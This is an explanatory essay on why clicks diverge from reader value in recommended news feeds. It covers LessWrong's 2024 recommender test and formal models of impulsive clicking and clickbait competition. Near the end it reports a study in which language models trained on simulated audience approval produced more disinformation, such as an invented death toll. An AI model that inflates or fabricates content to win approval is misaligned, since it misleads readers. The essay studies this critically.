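# Clicks and reader value in recommended news feeds: why they diverge and how to measure the gap

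## How does a news feed choose what to show, and what does a click record?

A news feed is a list of articles, posts or videos that a website or app puts together for a reader who hasn't searched for anything in particular. Examples include Facebook's Feed; Google Discover, which suggests articles to people on their phones; and a feed run by the Czech company Seznam.cz, which mixes news, entertainment, videos and podcasts for millions of people a day. A feed usually has far more to show than anyone will look at. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it began to rank posts by algorithm, its users were missing 70% of what was in their feeds (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

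Many feeds once put the newest item on top, and some simple ones still sort items by a formula of votes and age. Most large feeds now rely on a recommender system, software that picks and orders items for each reader separately. These systems usually use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the reader will click, reply, like, share or linger. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, lists Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit among the companies that switched to engagement-based ranking.

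### From candidate items to a ranked page

Facebook's steps are fairly typical. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the system first gathers the posts from a person's friends, Pages and groups, except any flagged for breaking the site's rules. A small, fast model then cuts these to about 500. The remaining posts are the candidate items, which *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines as items plausibly of interest to a particular user in a particular context. The system makes this early cut because running every prediction on every post would slow the page down. The first pass can be crude because it only has to select posts, without ordering them.

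The next step is to predict how the reader will respond to each post. Feed has over 100 prediction models, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. Separate models estimate how likely the reader is to click on some part of a post, how likely they are to share it, and how long they will watch a video in it. Another estimates how likely they are to follow a link to an outside website and how long they will stay there. All of these models look for patterns in how people with a similar history acted on similar items. Their output is often a probability. If an accurate model predicts a click with probability 0.06, about six in a hundred similar showings should end in a click. Most of these probabilities are small. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

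A feed can't sort by a hundred predictions at once, so it needs a single number for each item. As Cunningham and colleagues report, the core of that number is typically a weighted sum. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(click) × p(click) + w(like) × p(like) + w(share) × p(share) + …

In an invented example, a site gives a click a weight of 1, a like 5 and a share 20, and it has two items to place in the same reader's feed.

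| Item | p(click) | p(like) | p(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe what the mayor did next" | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.21 |
| "City budget: what changes in April" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.24 |

The budget report goes on top, although the reader is only half as likely to click on it. If the site counted clicks alone, the story about the mayor would rank first, 0.12 to 0.06. Both rankings use the same predictions but different weights, which people at the company choose.

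In the formula Facebook introduced in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, but in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Real scores often have hundreds more terms than the example, and Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for working out which weights would keep people coming back in the long run. X (formerly Twitter) also ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes. Seznam.cz predicts only the chance of a click and the time the reader will spend on the item, and combines them with its own formula instead of a plain sum, as Blahut, Koupil and colleagues explain in *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*.

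The feed then sorts items by score and usually makes a few corrections, because a raw ranking tends to fill up with one source or one kind of post. Facebook avoids long runs of videos or of posts from the same group, then inserts recommended posts and ads. Seznam.cz sends items in batches of 20 as the reader scrolls.

Finally, the system logs which items it showed, their positions, whether the reader clicked, and how long they stayed. This log is the training data for the next version of the model, and Seznam.cz updates its model every five minutes. The log has two well-known flaws. People pay more attention to the top of a page, so a click on the first item partly reflects its position, and engineers have to separate that effect from the reader's interest in the item. The log also doesn't show how the reader would have reacted to items the feed never showed them.

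### What a click records

An impression is one showing of one item to one reader. The clickthrough rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so 40 clicks on 1,000 impressions give a CTR of 4%. CTR does not measure anything that happens after the click.

Readers decide whether to click based on a headline, usually a picture, and perhaps the publisher's name. A click therefore records their expectation that the article is worth opening, and it is logged before they find out whether it was. Someone who closes the page in annoyance after three seconds adds as much to the click-through rate (CTR) as someone who reads to the end and forwards the article to a friend.

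The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of web ads that show earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any ad, so if a revolting picture gets even 0.1% of people to click out of morbid curiosity, the ad system counts it as a success, even if they hit the back button as soon as they see the page.

Clickbait takes advantage of the same gap. It is content whose headline draws more clicks than the content merits, often by withholding or exaggerating information. Blahut and colleagues describe the standard trick as a "curiosity gap", in which the headline reveals enough to make people curious but too little to satisfy them unless they click. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clickthrough rate, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, so it switched to ranking by how long people were likely to watch.

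Two measures of behaviour after the click recover some of the missing information. Dwell time is how long a reader stays on an item after clicking, and bounce rate is the share of clicks followed by an almost immediate exit. At Seznam.cz, some clickbait headlines had many bounces, but others led to articles that kept people reading. The company's clickbait detector uses only titles, so it also flags decent articles with lurid headlines, and an article that delivers what its headline promises isn't clickbait in the sense above.

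Clicks, dwell time and shares are evidence of revealed preference, which is what a reader's behaviour suggests they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain that engagement-based ranking algorithms treat a person's engagement with an item as a sign that the person wants to see it. Stated preference is what a reader says they want when asked, for example in a survey about whether a post was worth their time. The two can differ because scrolling is fast and largely automatic, while answering a question takes at least a moment's thought. In *Bonsai* (2026), a paper about software that lets people design their own feeds, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues note that many users act on impulse and later wish they had acted differently.

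A reader-minded editor would care about the number of endorsed items, meaning items that readers would, on reflection, want the feed to have shown them. Neither kind of preference quite matches this number, and nobody can observe it directly. Survey answers and clicks are both evidence about it, but either can mislead. For example, people may well say in a survey that they want more foreign news and then find that it bores them.

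A reader can also endorse being shown an item, whether or not they click on it. A headline like "Harbour bridge to close until Monday" may be all a commuter needs. They are glad they saw it, but because they don't click, the click-through rate falls slightly.

### Why sites count clicks anyway

Companies that run feeds are aware of most of this. Meta writes that no one prediction is a perfect gauge of a post's value to the reader. Companies still use clicks and similar signals largely because there are so many of them. Every impression produces a yes or a no, usually within seconds, and the site doesn't have to ask the reader anything. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second clips and skipping half of those shown, leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they trained on what people watched, rather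 than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching.

Votes and survey answers, by contrast, need the reader to stop and do something extra. Facebook has more than 2 billion users, and when the company began asking people how well the short videos in its Reels feed matched their interests, it collected thousands of responses a day. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) calls such feedback "extremely sparse". It may still be worth more per answer. Moehring and colleagues argue that a completed survey or a long comment is a stronger and less ambiguous sign of what someone wants than a click or a like. There is a statistical advantage as well, since a site can put its survey to a random sample of users and impressions, whereas a small minority of heavy users often produces most of the clicks and likes.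 (Plenty of people ignore the survey, of course, and Meta has to weight the replies to correct for that.)

Money also influences what a feed shows. A site funded by advertising earns more this quarter if people click and scroll more, and Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward their product teams for these short-term gains.

### How a site tests a change

To find out whether a new version of its feed is better than the old one, a company usually runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. The control group keeps the old feed, and the other group gets the new one. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in every other respect, apart from chance differences. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the change must have caused the difference. Companies normally report the result as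 a relative lift, the difference divided by the control group's figure. If CTR is 4.0% in the control group and 4.6% in the other, the lift is 15%, even though the gap is only 0.6 percentage points. Seznam.cz also runs A/A tests, in which both groups get the same feed, to measure how much results differ by chance alone.

The tests that decide whether a change goes live typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Tests this short also favour CTR, because clicks accumulate within days, while a reader who gradually decides that a site is a waste of time may take months to leave it.

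Clicks can therefore be used twice, first in the score that ranks the items and then in the test that evaluates the ranking. A model that is better at finding items people click on will tend to pass a test that counts clicks. The test does establish that the new feed caused more clicking, but not whether clicks were the right thing to count.

Suppose a test shows CTR up by 15%. The feed may have become better at matching, so that people who care about housing policy now see the housing stories they used to miss. Or it may have found more headlines that people can't resist and later wish they had. Either change would produce the same 15% rise. Google (2026) evidently considers the second a current problem, because one stated aim of its February update to Discover was to reduce sensational content and clickbait. But people often click on things because they want to read them, and El Malki and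 colleagues, who are critics of engagement-based ranking, grant that it can make an app feel enjoyable and relevant. We therefore need evidence beyond CTR to tell whether readers are getting more of what they endorse when it rises.

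## What happened when LessWrong tested recommendations on its front page?

LessWrong is a discussion site where people post long essays about reasoning, science and, above all, AI. In the spring of 2024 its staff tested a recommender system on the front page and wrote publicly about the work as they did it. They reported a large rise in click-through rate (CTR), but said they didn't like how the system had achieved it.

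### From one list to a rented engine

Until then, nearly everyone who opened the front page saw the same list. A post's place on it depended on its age and its karma, which is the running total of readers' votes:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

The site chooses the constants a and b, and the score falls as the post gets older. LessWrong took the formula from Hacker News, a site for technology links. Readers could also raise or lower particular topics for themselves, and the site boosted posts on rationality by default because at one point AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

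In *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)*, Ruby (2024), a member of the LessWrong team, explained why the team wanted to change the front page list. The old list had merits. Voters knew roughly what their votes would do, and anyone discussing a new post could assume that others had at least read its title. But the list showed almost nothing except recent posts, even though the site had more than ten years of posts. Ruby thought it extremely unlikely that the most important posts for a newcomer had all appeared in the past week or two.

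The LessWrong team used a recommender from Recombee, a company that sells recommendations as an online service, instead of building its own. LessWrong sent Recombee a record of which posts each reader clicked on, read, and voted on, and Recombee sent back posts for that reader. A post counted as read if the reader scrolled far enough to reach the comments, even if they had skipped the post itself. The team didn't know which algorithms Recombee used on these signals.

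Ruby anticipated the danger in the April post, which describes three conditions that make a recommender especially risky: the target is only a loose proxy for value, the designers don't see what their users see, and the designers' incentives let them accept that. The team planned to guard against this by using the recommendations themselves, interviewing readers and watching many statistics at once.

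At first the recommendations were in a separate tab that logged-in readers could choose. A month later, people who used the new tabs had higher clickthrough rates than those who didn't. Ruby discounted this difference, attributing it to the kind of person who switches tabs at all. That seems right, since someone who goes looking for new features is probably keener on the site to begin with.

By then the team had also settled on a mixed list, called Enriched, which took half its posts from the old formula and half from Recombee. The team had first asked Recombee to supply both halves, one with a strong bias towards new posts, but the results were inconsistent. Interleaving the old list with the recommendations worked better and kept part of the front page the same for everyone.

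### The A/B test and the groups' different starting points

On 13 May 2024 the team began switching a random group of users to Enriched automatically, though anyone could switch back. The test group had 921 users and the control group about 3,000. After about 18 hours, the click-through rate in the test group had gone up. The team thought the rise looked real but warned that some of it could be due to the list being new to users.

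The team also compared the two groups' behavior in the previous month, when both still had the old list. The test group's CTR had been about 7% lower than the control group's. The gap may have come from chance or a fault in the group assignment, and the team said it hadn't investigated.

A gap that existed before the test changes the estimated lift. The figures below are invented, apart from the 7%.

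| | CTR in the month before | CTR during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 4.00% | 4.20% |
| Test group | 3.72% | 4.83% |
| Test group compared with control | 7% lower | 15% higher |

Comparing the two groups' CTRs during the test gives a lift of 15% (4.83 / 4.20 = 1.15), but the test group's CTR was already 7% lower before the test. If that gap had persisted and the new list had made no difference, the test group's CTR would have been about 3.91%. Its actual CTR of 4.83% is about 1.24 times that, so the adjusted lift is 24%. In general, the adjusted ratio is the ratio during the test divided by the ratio before it, here 1.15 / 0.93.

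This adjustment assumes that the whole gap would have lasted. If the test group just had a slow month, some of the gap would have closed anyway, and the full correction would count that recovery as an effect of the new list. If half of the gap would have lasted, the baseline ratio is 0.965 and the lift is about 19%. A more careful correction scales the gap by how well people's past clicking predicts their later clicking.

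LessWrong's test group already clicked less than the control group before the test, so correcting for that gap raises the recommender's estimated effect on clicks. The early result may have been wrong for other reasons, but this gap did not inflate it.

The team already had another worry, that the posts people clicked on were mostly not the ones it had hoped the system would find. They leaned towards clickbait and must-read news. The older recommendations seemed better to the team but appeared to get fewer clicks. The team made a note to check whether people who opened recommended posts upvoted them as often as other posts, and it considered penalising new posts. It wanted more data from the existing set-up before changing anything.

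### What the extra clicks were for

In June Ruby published a fuller account, *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*. In the earliest results, CTR was 20 to 30% higher in the randomly assigned test group than in the control group. When the team looked more closely, it found that the system did this by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. Ruby's example was a post called "If you weren't such an idiot...". Ruby wrote that the algorithm was "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective".

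The size of the lift is hard to check because the team didn't publish a table of clicks and impressions for each group, which would have let others work out the margin of error. The team also didn't report whether the 20 to 30% figure already accounted for the earlier gap. If it didn't, and if the figure came from the same two groups, fully correcting for the gap would raise it to between 29 and 40%.

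The evidence for the lift is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Ruby and colleagues judged by eye which posts were clickbait, and they had a definite idea of what they wanted the site to recommend. They published neither a list of the posts nor a count. The system probably favoured arresting headlines, and looking at the headlines can show whether it did. Showing that the posts weren't worth opening requires asking readers or finding some other sign of what they thought.

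Ruby reported that votes didn't help measure how much readers valued posts. Few readers voted, and those who did seemed to vote on the clickbait-like posts at least as much as on newer ones. They voted much less on old posts, perhaps because a vote on a ten-year-old essay seems pointless. Ruby wasn't sure that this meant people valued the old posts less.

Ruby concluded that votes couldn't separate good posts from clickbait. But some of these posts may have been good, and the team may have judged their titles too harshly. If readers opened "If you weren't such an idiot...", liked it and voted it up, the recommender had served them well. The reported votes are consistent with both explanations. They would be more informative if the team had also published how often people voted a post up after opening it, a comparison it had planned in May. The case is therefore decent evidence that a recommender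 using clicks, reading and votes will favor catchy headlines, but weaker evidence that this left readers worse off.

### Rotation and age quotas

The team made two main corrections. The first was to rotation, the rate at which a recommended post is replaced by others. Ruby hadn't configured this well at the start, so readers kept seeing the same few posts from the top of Recombee's list, which were the most clickbait-like. Once posts rotated out, readers saw items from further down the list.

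The second was a set of age quotas. Of the recommended posts, 50% had to be more than a year old, 30% between 30 and 365 days old, and 20% less than 30 days old. An Enriched list of 20 posts would have ten recommendations, with five, three and two from these age groups. The other ten posts still came from the old formula, which mostly picks posts from the past week, so about 12 of the 20 would be less than 30 days old.

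LessWrong needed the quotas because the recommender was strongly biased toward new posts. Ruby guessed that it had learned this bias from the old front page. Readers had mostly clicked and voted on recent posts because those were the posts the site had shown them, and the recommender treated that history as evidence of what they liked.

Ruby reported that the corrections changed what people saw and lowered CTR, and that the quotas caused most of the drop. The team didn't publish how much of the original lift remained. It accepted the lower CTR, and Ruby called this "the obviously correct choice" compared with letting the site drift towards clickbait. On 21 June the team made Enriched the default front page for logged-in users, as it announced in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*.

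An age quota is an odd way to reduce clickbait, as Ruby admitted. It doesn't detect clickbait, and old posts can have lurid titles too. If it works, it works by forcing variety. The team judged the outcome by click-through rate and by reading the recommendations to see if they looked good. Ruby gave post quality 7 out of 10 and personalisation 6 out of 10. Those scores are honest but not independent, because Ruby built the system.

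A smaller finding from the same weeks shows how hard the clicks were to interpret. The team tried not to recommend posts that people had already read. It then found that posts a reader had opened without scrolling to the end had a CTR of about 10%, compared with about 4% for other posts. These readers may have been glad of the chance to finish the posts, or the same headline may have attracted them twice. The team expected to try putting some of these posts back into the recommendations.

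### What readers objected to

Several readers disliked the idea before they had seen much of the results. In the comments on *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)*, one predicted that recommenders would inevitably end up in self-reinforcing loops and asked for suggested searches based on topic tags, so people could see exactly what they were choosing. Another didn't want more selection that nobody could inspect. A third proposed picking old posts at random from those with high karma, adjusted for the growth in vote totals over the years, which would resurface them without tracking individuals. Privacy also came up, because even people who never opened the recommendations had their browsing data sent to Recombee. The team replied that it trusted the company about as much as it trusted itself.

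Ruby had raised the loss of a shared front page as a drawback before the critics did. Discussion collects under a few posts when everyone reads the same "newspaper", and comments may spread too thinly for conversations to start if each person gets a different list. Keeping half of the list the same for everyone partly addressed this. One reader still went back to the old list after the June change, explaining that old posts were welcome if people were discussing them in an interesting way, but not just because people were clicking on them.

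One reader scored the 12 recommended posts on a scale from −10 to 10, and they averaged 0.25. When someone asked for a comparison, the reader also scored 15 posts from the old list, which averaged −0.33. Half of the recommended posts got a positive score, compared with six of the 15 from the old list. The difference is tiny and comes from one person on one occasion, but these scores are the closest thing to a direct measure of reader value in the episode. Other comments were clearly favourable. One reader found that Enriched was "mostly working very well", and another enjoyed getting old posts.

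The best suggestion came from a commenter on *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, who proposed changing the recommender's target to reward posts that bring people back to the site after a week, a month or a quarter. When a reader opens an article, the system would credit whatever that reader opened some weeks earlier. A post that tricks people into clicking should then earn little credit, because annoyed readers gradually stop visiting.

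This would address part of the problem, but slowly. If a reader opened forty posts last month and has now returned, all forty get the same credit, and a site with a few thousand test users would need a long time to learn which posts made a difference. People also return out of habit. When LessWrong announced its next feed, one user replied that they already spent more time on the site than they endorsed.

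### The feed since 2024

That next feed arrived in May 2025. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* describes a scrolling page of posts, comments and short notes, intended to replace the front page's list of recent discussion. Ruby opened the announcement by conceding that such feeds are "rightly regarded with suspicion". LessWrong doesn't earn money from extra scrolling, but donors like to see rising metrics, and Ruby admitted wanting credit for a successful feature.

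The announcement promised to tell users how the feed chose items and to give them control over the mix. Ruby wanted to judge the feed by how quickly it led people to something substantive, including how long they spent on posts they opened from it, rather than by how long they scrolled. Another possible measure was "unregretted user minutes": after a certain number of items, the feed would show people a card with a question about how they felt about using it. The announcement contains no results from this proposal. Some of the suggested posts still came from Recombee, the engine behind Enriched, so how they were chosen remained opaque.

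Reactions were again mixed. One user who had tried the feed for a few weeks said its average quality was better than the old recent-discussion list's. Others complained that it pushed drama, or that they felt manipulated by any list arranged by an algorithm. The team later ended an A/B test of the feed and removed the setting for turning it off. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, listed the feed among the site's three biggest coding projects of 2025. It also reported almost twice as many visitors that year, but people had begun arriving from language models every day, so the increase doesn't show whether the feed was good.

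Some readers wanted everything in date order. One wrote in *how do you read less wrong* that they used to scroll back through all the new posts and comments until they reached something they recognised. They could still do this for posts, on a separate page, but comments were now mixed with recommended items from years ago. Ruby suggested that people with this complaint use the "Following" view, which leaves out recommendations and shows only people the reader follows. One of them pointed out that this excludes new users, whose posts they most often replied to.

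## Why would ranking by predicted clicks favour items that readers value less?

LessWrong's recommender worked as the team had specified, but it surfaced headlines the team didn't want. Even a feed that predicts clicks perfectly can have this problem if the articles people click on most aren't the ones they are most glad to have opened. The table illustrates this with invented figures for six articles.

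| Article | CTR | Share of clickers who endorse it | Endorsed reads per 100 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 20% | 2.40 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3.00 |
| C | 9% | 35% | 3.15 |
| D | 7% | 70% | 4.90 |
| E | 6% | 80% | 4.80 |
| F | 5% | 90% | 4.50 |

An endorsed read is a click on an endorsed item. If the feed shows all six articles equally often, the CTR is 8.2% and readers get 3.8 endorsed reads per 100 impressions. If it shows the same readers only the three of these articles with the highest CTRs, the CTR rises by about 27% to 10.3%, but endorsed reads fall by about 25% to 2.85 per 100 impressions. Clicks that readers don't endorse rise from 4.4 to 7.5 per 100 impressions.

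The same switch can help readers if the endorsement rate for A, B and C is higher. Suppose 60% of the people who click on A, B or C endorse them, and the figures for D, E and F stay the same. Showing only A, B and C then raises endorsed reads by 13%, from 5.5 to 6.2 per 100 impressions. Clickers still endorse D, E and F at a higher rate, but the extra clicks on A, B and C make up for the difference. The switch raises endorsed reads whenever the rate for A, B and C is above about 46%. If all six articles had the same rate, clicks and endorsed reads would both rise by 27%.

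### Selecting on a proxy

A click depends partly on the appeal of the headline and partly on the value of the article, as far as readers can guess it. As a simplification, suppose that each item has a click score that is the sum of the two, measured in the same units, and that both follow a bell curve:

click score = appeal + value

Whether picking items by click score raises or lowers their average value then depends on the sign of

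variance(value) + covariance(appeal, value)

If appeal and value are unrelated, their covariance is zero and picking by clicks raises average value, but it may raise appeal much more. Suppose the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of value, and the feed shows the top 1% of its candidates, such as five out of 500. Those items will be about 2.4 standard deviations above average in appeal but only 1.2 in value. Ranking directly by value would have raised the value figure to about 2.7.

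Picking items by predicted clicks lowers their average value only if the correlation between appeal and value is below −(standard deviation of value ÷ standard deviation of appeal), which is −0.5 in this example. At a correlation of −0.7, the top 1% of items by clicks would be about 0.7 standard deviations below average in value. If value varies more than appeal does, no correlation can be negative enough, so picking by clicks always raises average value slightly. Picking a smaller share of the items makes the rise or fall larger, which matters for a feed that shows a handful of items out of hundreds.

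### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that people click on things they don't endorse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model why they might. The platform in their model tries to make its users happy and doesn't care about advertising, but it can only observe how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

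Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and goes through a stream of items one at a time. Three numbers describe the stream:

- **Value (v)** is the average worth of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer.

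A fourth number, W, is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing in return. So:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The formulas give the results below for W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, which are also invented values.

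| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 items | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As a platform makes its items more moreish, engagement rises by half and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero. They think this describes a familiar kind of heavy user, one who suddenly deletes their account.

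Engagement can be a reasonable guide to value. If nothing is moreish and the platform raises value and span, longer sessions mean happier users. If the more moreish items are also the more enjoyable ones, engagement and value rise together up to a point and then diverge. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which of these situations it is in.

Whenever the most engaging mix of content is worse for the user than the best available mix, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span with less value per item. For example, a long series of instructional videos has a longer span and less value per item than a single short video that would have been enough. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. News feeds seem unlikely to meet this condition, since they may carry stories as different in value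 as a war and a celebrity's haircut, but a feed can fail it and still serve people well.

Session length isn't the same as clicks, but an extension of the model is closer to a page of headlines. In it, the user scans several previews and immediately clicks the first one that appeals to the impulsive self. The reflective self chooses only if none does. If each headline has a 10% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 27% on a page of three and 65% on a page of ten. A longer list therefore gives the reflective self better options but less chance to choose among them. Maximising engagement tends to produce a longer list than is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it produces a shorter one.

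### How far to trust the two selves

These results are theorems, so they depend on their assumptions. The most contestable assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this view without trying to prove it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) uses a similar split between "enrichment" and "temptation", and lets enrichment mean stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else that users genuinely want. But these can conflict, as when people ask for more foreign news and then find it dull.

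*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of social media users aged 18 to 24, cites earlier research in which people engaged with misinformation, divisive politics and highly emotional posts that they didn't consciously value. This is evidence that clicks and stated wishes differ, but weaker evidence that impulse is the reason or that people's stated wishes are the better guide to what is good for them.

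The model also assumes that the reflective self knows what an average visit is worth and stays away from a feed that would leave it worse off, so the average visit can never have negative value. Real people may misjudge what a visit is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. If people do overrate the feed, ranking by engagement could do more harm than the model allows.

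Other assumptions keep the mathematics simple. Items are independent of each other, and users don't form habits, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may account for much overuse. Users also never try to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who do, with the reflective self holding back from tempting content so that the algorithm stops offering it. If tempting items hold a user for twice as long as worthwhile ones, the user has to turn down the tempting ones more than half the time before the algorithm does better by switching to worthwhile ones.

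Finally, platforms can use the model to decide what to look for beyond engagement. If a site surveys people after their sessions, satisfaction should eventually rise with session length when span exceeds moreishness, and fall when moreishness exceeds span. Other bad signs are longer sessions combined with fewer people turning up, and a large number of users who leave as soon as the app suggests a break. A company could check all of these with data it has or could collect, and would learn more about its own feed that way than from the theorems.

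### Writers respond to the ranking

So far the articles have been fixed, and the feed has only chosen among them. But publishers can see what a feed promotes and write more of it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, treat this as a game between creators who compete to be shown. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality to put into it and how much "gaming", meaning clickbait and other tricks that raise engagement but make the item worse for the reader. In the simplest version:

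engagement = quality + gaming

value to the reader = quality − gaming/t + α

cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is what an item is worth to the reader if its creator puts no effort into it. The number γ is at least 0 and below 1, so gaming takes less effort than quality. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those worth at least zero to the reader, and its creator earns 1. Immorlica and colleagues work out the equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy.

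The first result is that gaming and quality rise together. Raising engagement takes less effort through gaming than through quality, so creators use gaming first. But readers reject items that have negative value to them, so a creator who adds more gaming eventually has to add just enough quality to keep the value from falling below zero. With t = 1 and α = 1, an item with 1.5 units of gaming needs 0.5 of quality, and an item with 1.8 of gaming needs 0.8. The second item is more sensational, better made and more engaging, but both give the reader a value of zero.

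This is the opposite of the six-article example, where the catchiest articles were the ones readers endorsed least. It might also help explain why votes were of so little use at LessWrong. If good writers also write lurid headlines, a lurid headline is weak evidence that an article is bad. But even when an article is well made, the reader might have been happier with it under a plain title.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the pattern in survey data on Twitter, in which 1,730 people rated posts from their own feeds. They measured gaming by how angry each post's author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but small, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones, and for non-political posts in chronological feeds it was indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and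 the same correlation would appear if anger simply attracts likes.

The second, counterintuitive result is that when all readers have the same tolerance, the average quality of what they read falls if gaming takes more effort. Creators still need gaming to win the ranking, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might do better to publish their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working them out. The theorem varies only the effort that gaming takes and keeps the ranking fixed, so it doesn't show that penalties on clickbait, which change what the ranking rewards, would backfire.

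The other results concern how engagement ranking compares with the alternatives:

- **Against ranking by quality.** Engagement ranking can end up with *less* engagement if readers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks. Each creator then aims at a small group and has little reason to invest in quality. If readers are all alike, engagement ranking gets at least as much engagement as quality ranking does.
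- **Against random choice.** If readers are alike and an effortless item is worth something to them (α above zero), they are worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform picked at random. With two kinds of reader, a version of the model based on watch time can go either way.

The unfavourable comparison with random choice depends on how much readers value what creators make when they aren't competing. Under random choice, creators put in no effort, and readers get the baseline value α. A positive α may be a fair assumption for holiday photos, but a news report made without effort is probably worth nothing. If α is zero or less, the theorem gives a tie, with readers getting zero from both systems.

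A bigger difficulty is that readers in the model know what an item is worth before they open it, whereas clickbait works because real readers don't. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and for clicks they reinterpret the model so that a reader whose value drops below zero leaves the platform. The model then describes how much clickbait a site can show before readers leave, which is a slower process than a single click.

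*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) also models creators, but it uses engagement as a stand-in for users' welfare and gives each item a single quality, so clickbait can't arise in it. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) looks at regularisation, a setting that restrains a recommender's estimates of people's tastes to protect them from noise. The best setting is weaker when creators compete, so a site that tunes its feed on a fixed stock of articles may make the regularisation too strong.

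Readers' reactions can also feed back into the ranking. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a loop in which people respond to items near the top and their responses determine what appears there next. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. *Crowding Out the Truth*, a working paper on a similar loop, derives a trade-off between a platform's engagement and its users' welfare.

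### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated the pressure on creators, using language models as both the writers and the audience. The writers were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the social media task, each model wrote pairs of posts about real news articles, and 20 simulated readers, all played by gpt-4o-mini with different personas, commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writer on the posts that most readers had chosen. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles and used gpt-4o to flag disinformation.

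| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Posts with disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, choices only | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The abstract reports Qwen's best result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Llama also became more popular with the audience, but it produced less disinformation. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common with both models, though they stayed below 2%. The effect of training for approval on disinformation therefore evidently depends on the model.

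In one small example of an invented detail, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post said 80. The simulated readers judged the posts without seeing the article, much as people judge a headline before reading the story, so their choices would not have penalised the error.

It's unclear how much of this applies to people. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, not the news posts, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The experiment also has no ranking algorithm and no readers who can leave, so it tests whether made-up content can win approval but gives little evidence of how often that happens in a real feed.

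### Feeds as selection environments

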